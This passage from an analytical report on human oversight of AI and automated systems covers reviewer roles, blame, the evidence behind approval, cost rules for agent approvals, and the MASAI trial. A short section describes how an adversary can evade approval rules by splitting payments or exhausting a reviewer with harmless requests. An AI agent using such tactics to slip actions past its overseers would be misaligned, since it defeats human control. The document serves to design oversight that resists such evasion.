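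Crootof and colleagues warn of what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume that the pair will combine the strengths of both, when it can also combine their weaknesses. For instance, a machine might overlook an unusual circumstance and a tired reviewer might accept the result.

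They also point out that catching errors is only one reason to include a person. The table lists the roles they identify, with an example test for each.

| Role | What the person is there to do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and decisions that do not suit the situation | Compare decisions with and without the person |
| Resilience | Keep the system safe when it fails | Run emergency drills |
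| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Check the reasons against the case record |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as an individual | Ask whether that person got a hearing |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Check whether the person could change it |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that somebody has acted | Ask what would change without the person |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Measure the delay |
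| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a human | Count the jobs |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Check whether users get help |

A reviewer can succeed in one role and fail in another. A 30-second pause is a drawback if the reviewer is there to correct errors, but it is the purpose of a reviewer who is there to slow decisions down. If a law requires "a human in the loop" without naming the role, a company can't know whom to hire, and a regulator can't tell whether that person is doing the job.

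Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Article 14 is fairly specific about what overseers must be able to do, but it still combines roles that need different skills. Overriding a doubtful hiring recommendation requires knowledge of the job and the applicant, while stopping a failing machine requires quick diagnosis. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the person and machine as one system, and they draw lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

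### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the company behind it but harms the operator, who may have had little control over what happened.

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal investigators identified the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had an inadequate safety culture and did too little to prevent inattention. Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two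 to one.

The driver could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had relied on one person to stay alert while the car did nearly all the driving, and blaming only the driver would leave that design in place.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. An investigation that considers only the person would miss the other four. The paper also cites four conditions for effective oversight. The person must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. A court could use these conditions when it assigns blame. A company that withheld the training or authority its reviewer needed should bear more of the responsibility.

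Chiodo and colleagues see an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. If a person can only accept or stop the machine's result, it is easy to establish what the person did, but the person may have no idea how the machine reached that result. If the person and the machine exchange questions and answers throughout, the person can explain more of the decision, but the two contributions are harder to separate. A record of every exchange would help, though it would not show how much the machine's earlier answers had shaped the person's later ones.

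### Reasons to keep a person who does not improve accuracy

Defenders of human review can reply to Green that such review has value even if it leaves the error rate unchanged. An appeal, for instance, lets people supply facts the software lacked. Suppose software wrongly refuses 300 of 10,000 benefit claims. If 100 of those claimants appeal, along with 300 whom the software refused correctly, officials review 400 cases instead of 10,000 and can correct up to 100 errors. The other 200 wrongful refusals stand, perhaps because the claimants did not understand the refusal or lacked the time to contest it. Appeals also rarely correct mistakes that favour the claimant, who has no reason to complain.

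Dignity is another reason to require human review. Someone who loses a job or a home may reasonably want a person to listen and explain, even if the decision stays the same. This supports holding a hearing, but it does little to justify having a clerk approve the decision after five seconds with the file and no contact with the person affected.

A named official can also give reasons for a decision, apologise for it or lose their job over it without approving every case. The head of an agency can answer for the choice to use an algorithm, its error rate and the appeals process. Making a junior reviewer answer for these instead would create the crumple zone that Elish describes.

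These benefits can conflict with accuracy. Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that people may be better served by a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. His argument is persuasive if a human decision-maker makes many more mistakes than the machine, since a hearing does little to make up for being wrongly jailed. The argument is weaker if the difference is small, or if a machine can decide first and a person can hear appeals. If a legislature accepts more errors for the sake of dignity or accountability, it should at least know how many more to expect.

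### Evidence a regulator could demand

A company's records can show that its human review is only a formality. ProPublica (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a patient's file in that time. Cigna disputed the report and described the process as a way to speed up routine payments.

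Review time is only a minimum check, because a reviewer can look at a file for five minutes and still accept the machine's output uncritically. Approval rates are also ambiguous, as they were for coding agents. If a refusal rate were required, reviewers could meet it by refusing cases at random.

Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest for checking on reviewers, give more direct evidence. A regulator could require a company to report how many planted errors and how many correct proposals its reviewers refused. The test needs enough planted errors to give a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. The planted errors should also resemble the machine's real mistakes, or the company could inflate the result by planting obvious ones.

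Other evidence depends on the reviewer's role:

- For an approver, the company could show what information the person sees besides the machine's proposal, and what happened to reviewers who refused.
- For a supervisor, it could time the takeover in unannounced drills and compare it with the time before harm becomes permanent.
- For somebody who hears appeals, it could report how many people appealed, how long they waited and how often they won.

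A regulator should ask a company for its results with human reviewers and for the machine's results without them. If the reviewers make decisions less accurate, the company would have to change the review or justify it on grounds other than accuracy.

### What compliance costs

The European Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act that human oversight would cost an organisation using a high-risk system roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €30 an hour, that pays for about 167 to 267 hours of work. If each review takes five minutes, that is enough time for 2,000 to 3,200 cases a year, or roughly 8 to 13 per working day. This might be enough for a supervisor who checks a sample of decisions, but a bank that wanted an officer to review 100,000 loan applications would need about 8,300 hours, which would cost €250,000.

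Estimates for all of the Act's high-risk duties, including documentation and testing, are higher. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) reports an estimate of about €29,300 per system a year. These are forecasts, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet. An average per system is also a poor guide to the cost of a duty when that cost depends on the number of decisions.

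The Commission also expects its wider package of digital reforms, including the GDPR changes, to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to Turki. That figure does not show how much would come from less human review. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment of the package, so it has no comparable estimate of what people would lose if automated decisions became harder to challenge.

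## How to decide which actions need approval

An organisation can decide whether an action needs approval by comparing what a reviewer would save with what the review would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and *c* the reviewer's catch rate. Without review, the expected loss is *pL*. With review it is *pL*(1 − *c*), because the reviewer misses some harmful actions. Review therefore saves *pLc*, and approval is worth requiring when

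chance of harm × size of harm × catch rate > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrong refusals

A command with a 0.1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss has an expected harm of $50. In the coding-agent test described earlier, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, reviewing the command saves an average of $8.50 early in the session and $2.50 later. If each review costs $4, it is worth doing early but not late. The $4 might consist of $2 for four minutes of a reviewer's time, $1 for the delay, and $1 for wrong refusals (one correct action in 50, at $50 each). A manager who ignored how often reviewers miss dangerous commands would compare the $4 with the full $50 and require approval every time.

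A slower review can have a larger net gain than a quick one. If better information and more time raised the catch rate to 50% and the cost to $14, each review would save $25, for a net gain of $11, compared with at most $4.50 for the quick review.

Each approval request can also make the reviewer less likely to catch problems in later ones. Suppose ten requests, each with $1,000 of expected harm, arrive after 50 trivial ones. At a 5% catch rate, the reviewer prevents $500 of expected harm. If not requiring approval for the trivial requests kept the catch rate at 17%, the reviewer would prevent $1,700.

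Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action for a set number of reviews, then got steadily worse. With that number set at 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, and 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64%. The result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, so it shows that requiring more approvals can be less safe, but not how often this happens with real people.

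### When an automatic check runs first

If software checks each action before a person does, the person can prevent only the harm that the software misses. In the coding test, the automatic check stopped 89% of dangerous commands, which would leave $5.50 of the $50 in harm. The testers stopped about 5% of the commands that the check allowed, so their review would save about 28 cents.

Without the check, a $4 review is worth its cost once expected harm exceeds about $29, given the testers' average catch rate of 13.6%. With the check, expected harm has to exceed about $700, such as a 0.1% chance of losing $700,000. That threshold could plausibly be anywhere from $340 to $1,500, because the testers stopped only six of the commands the check allowed. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where losses could be large enough to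 justify the cost.

The calculation changes if the person knows something the software does not. On the ambiguous tasks described earlier, Claude Code's check missed 67% of out-of-scope actions, which would leave $33.50 of the $50. A user who recognised a colleague's files half the time would save almost $17, well above the $4 cost. Nobody has measured how often users would recognise such files, so the 50% is only an illustration.

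### Whether a person or a machine should respond

Sometimes the choice is whether to give a decision to a person or a machine, rather than whether to add a person to an automated process. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for this choice based on expected value. Applying it requires knowing how often failures occur, the rates at which the person and the machine each miss failures and raise false alarms, and the gains and losses from their decisions.

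In the invented example below, a missed failure costs $50,000 and a false alarm costs $500.

| | Failures missed | False alarms | Expected cost if 1 case in 1,000 is a failure | Expected cost if 1 case in 500 is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20% | 1% | $15.00 | $25.00 |
| Machine | 5% | 3% | $17.50 | $20.00 |

When 1 in 1,000 cases is a failure, the person is cheaper, because the machine's extra false alarms cost about $10 per case and its fewer misses save only $7.50. When failures are twice as common, the saving from fewer misses rises to $15 per case, so the machine is cheaper. An organisation therefore can't choose on catch rates alone, and should repeat the comparison when the underlying system becomes more reliable.

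The time available can also determine whether an action should need approval. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a mathematical analysis of engine failure during take-off. The standard rule is to abort below a speed called V1 and continue at or above it. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide and begin to stop. The model accounts for false alerts, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and the consequences of wrong or late decisions.

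Inagaki found that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final say on whether to abort a takeoff. The pilot should decide when the plane is far below V1, the highest speed at which the crew can safely begin to abort, but the computer should decide when the plane is very close to V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

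Asking a pilot for consent near V1 is risky because the right answer can change before the pilot responds. If an aircraft is gaining 4 knots a second and an engine fails 6 knots below V1, a pilot who takes two seconds to respond will start braking 2 knots above it. An expected-cost calculation has to include the harm this delay could cause, which may be far greater than the value of the pilot's time.

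A better display can help but may not be enough. An "engine failure" alert leaves the pilot to work out whether to stop, so Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In later experiments, Inagaki and colleagues found that improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between person and computer did. The exact point for shifting authority depends on the costs and error rates put into the model.

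### Where the rule is weak

**Unknown probabilities** matter less when the decision isn't close. For the $50,000 command, a $4 review with a 17% catch rate breaks even when the chance of harm is about 1 in 2,100. A manager who puts the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 can require approval without settling on a figure. If the estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, they fall on both sides of the break-even point, so the rule doesn't settle the decision.

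People may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. These reviewers were simulated, but an organisation could test its own staff the same way before giving them a rule to apply.

**Rare disasters** are harder to assess because a clean record provides little evidence about them. After *n* actions without harm, the chance of harm per action could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that the $50,000 command is below the break-even point would therefore take about 6,400 harmless runs. For a possible loss of $50 million, it would take 6.4 million. An average also gives too little weight to a loss that would bankrupt the organisation or kill someone. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. One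 alternative is to choose the arrangement with the smallest worst-case loss, even if it costs more on average.

Errors shared by many copies of an agent can turn a tolerable risk into a disaster. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 0.1% chance of losing $50,000, the expected total loss is $50,000, and losing many times that amount is very unlikely. If all the copies have the same fault, the expected total is still $50,000, but it comes from a 0.1% chance of losing $50 million. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) warns that an overly broad access permission on a shared platform can affect every agent built there. One remedy is to release a new version to a few agents first and review their actions closely, since catching one error can then prevent many others.

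Errors can also spread from one action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this with *a* for the share of actions that nobody reviews, *r* for the cost of a review, *h* for the expected harm of an unreviewed action, and *β* for how strongly errors spread:

expected cost per action = (1 − *a*)*r* + *ah*(1 + *βa*)

In the paper's example, the cost of harm, *h*, is a third of the cost of a review, *r*, and the cheapest arrangement is to review about a fifth of actions. If errors did not spread, reviewing none would be cheapest. With reviews at $3 and harm at $1, reviewing a fifth of actions costs $2.22 per action, only 6 cents less than reviewing none. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every harmful action. If they caught less than about 44% of them, reviewing none would be cheapest, even if the errors they missed didn't spread.

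An adversary can respond to an approval rule by changing which actions are likely to be harmful. If only payments above $1,000 need approval, a thief will try many smaller ones. An attacker may also tire a reviewer with harmless requests before sending a harmful one. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer could withstand more of these requests when fewer routine actions were referred, but not indefinitely. Limits on the total value of actions help against splitting a large payment into smaller ones, and random checks make it harder to predict which actions will escape review.

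### Choosing a mixed design

Most organisations can combine approval for a few actions with supervision or automatic limits for the rest.

**Approval only for irreversible actions** suits systems where most mistakes are cheap to undo. If a company can restore a deleted database for $200, the expected harm of the command above falls from $50 to 20 cents, and a $4 review is no longer worth it. Adding an undo function can replace an approval step.

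Irreversibility alone is too broad a test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking a person whenever an action is irreversible, the agent's confidence is low, or the cost exceeds a preset limit. Nobody can unsend an email, so this rule would require approval for every routine reply. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also considers how much damage an action could do. In this framework, software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. This is closer to the expected-cost rule, but it depends on sorting the actions correctly.

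**Veto windows** suit actions that can wait and that should go ahead if nobody objects. The supervisor must be able to notice, understand and stop a harmful action before the window closes. A clerk who checks pending refunds on 80% of days, and catches 70% of the errors on those days, catches 56% of errors overall. If an unnoticed error would be disastrous, the safer default is not to act.

Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear power station. A veto window gave a shorter expected time to complete the emergency procedure than either requiring approval or acting first and informing the operator afterwards. Acting first put the least mental load on the operator, so the best design depended on whether speed or workload mattered more.

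**Approval of plans** suits long tasks whose main risks are visible at the start. As described earlier, users reject plans much more often than single commands. Suppose a plan leads to 40 actions with $1 of expected harm each, and half of that harm is visible in the plan. A reviewer who catches 60% of the visible harm prevents $12 of harm, which justifies a $10 review. Reviewing all 40 actions at $4 each would cost $160 to prevent at most $40 of harm. Plan review cannot catch the other half of the harm, so the agent still needs limits or checks while it works.

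**Referral of uncertain cases** suits systems that can judge reliably when they might be wrong. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent either acts on its prediction or refers the case to a person. If a review costs $4 and an error costs $100, the agent should refer cases in which its chance of being right is below 96%:

threshold = 1 − (cost of review / cost of error)

This assumes that the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) accounts for the reviewer's reliability in a system where one AI agent can pass a task to a more senior one. When no work remains on the task, the threshold becomes the reviewer's chance of being right minus the ratio of the two costs. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the ratio is 0.04, the agent should refer a case only when its own chance of being right is below 86%.

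An overconfident agent will refer too few cases. If it estimates a 97% chance of being right when the true figure is 90%, it will skip a $4 review and act at an expected cost of $10. An organisation should therefore compare the agent's stated confidence with its actual results before relying on it to refer cases.

**Random audits** suit frequent, low-stakes actions where a few errors are tolerable but a persistent fault is not. An auditor who samples 2% of actions has an 87% chance of selecting at least one of 100 faulty ones, but only an 18% chance if there are ten, and must then recognise the fault. Harmful actions usually take effect before anyone samples them, so audits are unsuitable as the only protection against severe harm.

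**Limits set in advance** suit risks that depend on things software can measure, such as the amount of a payment, its recipient or the number of payments an hour. They also help when there is no time for approval. Hsu and colleagues give the example of card-fraud software that accepts or declines a payment within milliseconds under preset rules. A shop could cap refunds at $200 each and $10,000 a day across all copies of its agent. The daily cap would limit losses from a fault shared by every copy or from a thief who splits payments to stay under $200, but it would also block correct refunds on an unusually busy day.

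### A randomised trial of selective review

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested selective human review in breast-cancer screening. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every examination, which is expensive, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, the readers were to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

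For examinations scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to read the images themselves before turning these marks on, although they could see the risk score from the start.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
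| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening used 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't always a benefit. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had more very early cancers confined to the milk ducts, but not more of the lowest-grade ones.

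The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. These include cancers that radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly after a clear result. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a final rate 12% lower in the AI group, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did, but it did not establish a reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 expert paper, also describes the 12% difference as not statistically significant.

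Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening might have found some of the other 65 anyway, and some might never have caused symptoms. Longer follow-up would help separate these explanations.

MASAI is strong evidence that an organisation can remove many human reviews without losing accuracy, if software directs the remaining reviews to the riskiest cases. It is weaker evidence for removing people altogether, because at least one radiologist read every examination. The trial introduced the risk scores, the image marks and the reduced reading together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It used one AI system and one make of mammography machine at four sites, and most of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Another hospital would need to check that its own software ranks risk equally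 well.

### Testing whether approval works

An organisation needs to know its own catch rate to apply the rule. Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank should have to prove that people really approve an agent's actions before it describes the agent as acting with human approval. The evidence would include how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and how many planted errors they catch. If the logs show that approvers accept proposals reflexively, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous, whatever its settings. Their September 2026 paper is a working draft and gives no results from banks that have tried this.

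Planted errors can be used to measure the catch rate, provided the system blocks them before they can do harm. The closer the catch rate is to break-even, which is 8% for the $50,000 command, the more planted errors are needed. If approvers catch 5 of 30, or 17%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%, so the test doesn't show whether approval is worth its cost. If they catch 17 of 100, the range is 11% to 26%, which is all above break-even, so approval is worth its cost. The errors should appear both early and late in a shift, because an average for the whole shift can hide a drop in the catch rate.

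Refusal rates and decision times are easier to collect but, as explained earlier, are weak evidence on their own. They are more useful when an organisation compares them across groups of requests. For example, approvers who spend as little time on high-risk requests as on routine ones are probably not reading them closely.

An organisation could also waive approval for a random selection of low-risk actions and compare the results. This would measure every effect of the approval step, including deterrence, but it works poorly when harm is rare. With 10,000 actions in each group, a 0.1% chance of harm and a 17% catch rate, the organisation would expect about ten harmful actions without approval and eight with it. Chance could easily produce that difference, so planted errors are a better test in such cases.

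### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

The results can then determine when an agent gets more freedom. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends widening what an agent may do only where evidence supports, among other things, the ability to detect failures, recover safely and keep people in control. A practical schedule could work as follows:

1. Require approval for a narrow class of actions. Before starting, set the largest acceptable loss and the evidence needed to continue.
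2. Run an automatic check on the same actions without letting it decide, and compare its catch rate and wrongful blocks with those of the approvers.
3. If the check does well enough, let it decide the cases with the smallest possible losses, with random audits and a limit on total losses.
4. Extend this to one more class of actions at a time, with fresh planted errors for each class.
5. Restore approval immediately after a serious error, or if audits find that the check is missing more than expected.

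A change to the system can invalidate earlier evidence. Hsu and colleagues propose that each assessment expire after a fixed period, or sooner if the bank changes the model in a way that could alter its behaviour, removes an important safeguard or lets the agent take more consequential actions. Because repeating the full assessment after frequent updates would be expensive, they allow partial retesting when a change affects only some of the evidence. Restoring human approval also requires people who still know the work, which is a reason to keep some cases under human review even when the check performs well.

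The schedule has to allow enough time for harm to appear. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women in the MASAI trial, found that cancer detection had not fallen. The researchers could not assess interval cancers until at least two years after screening. A company can likewise count failed payments within a day, but may need years to learn whether its software refused loans to people who would have repaid them.
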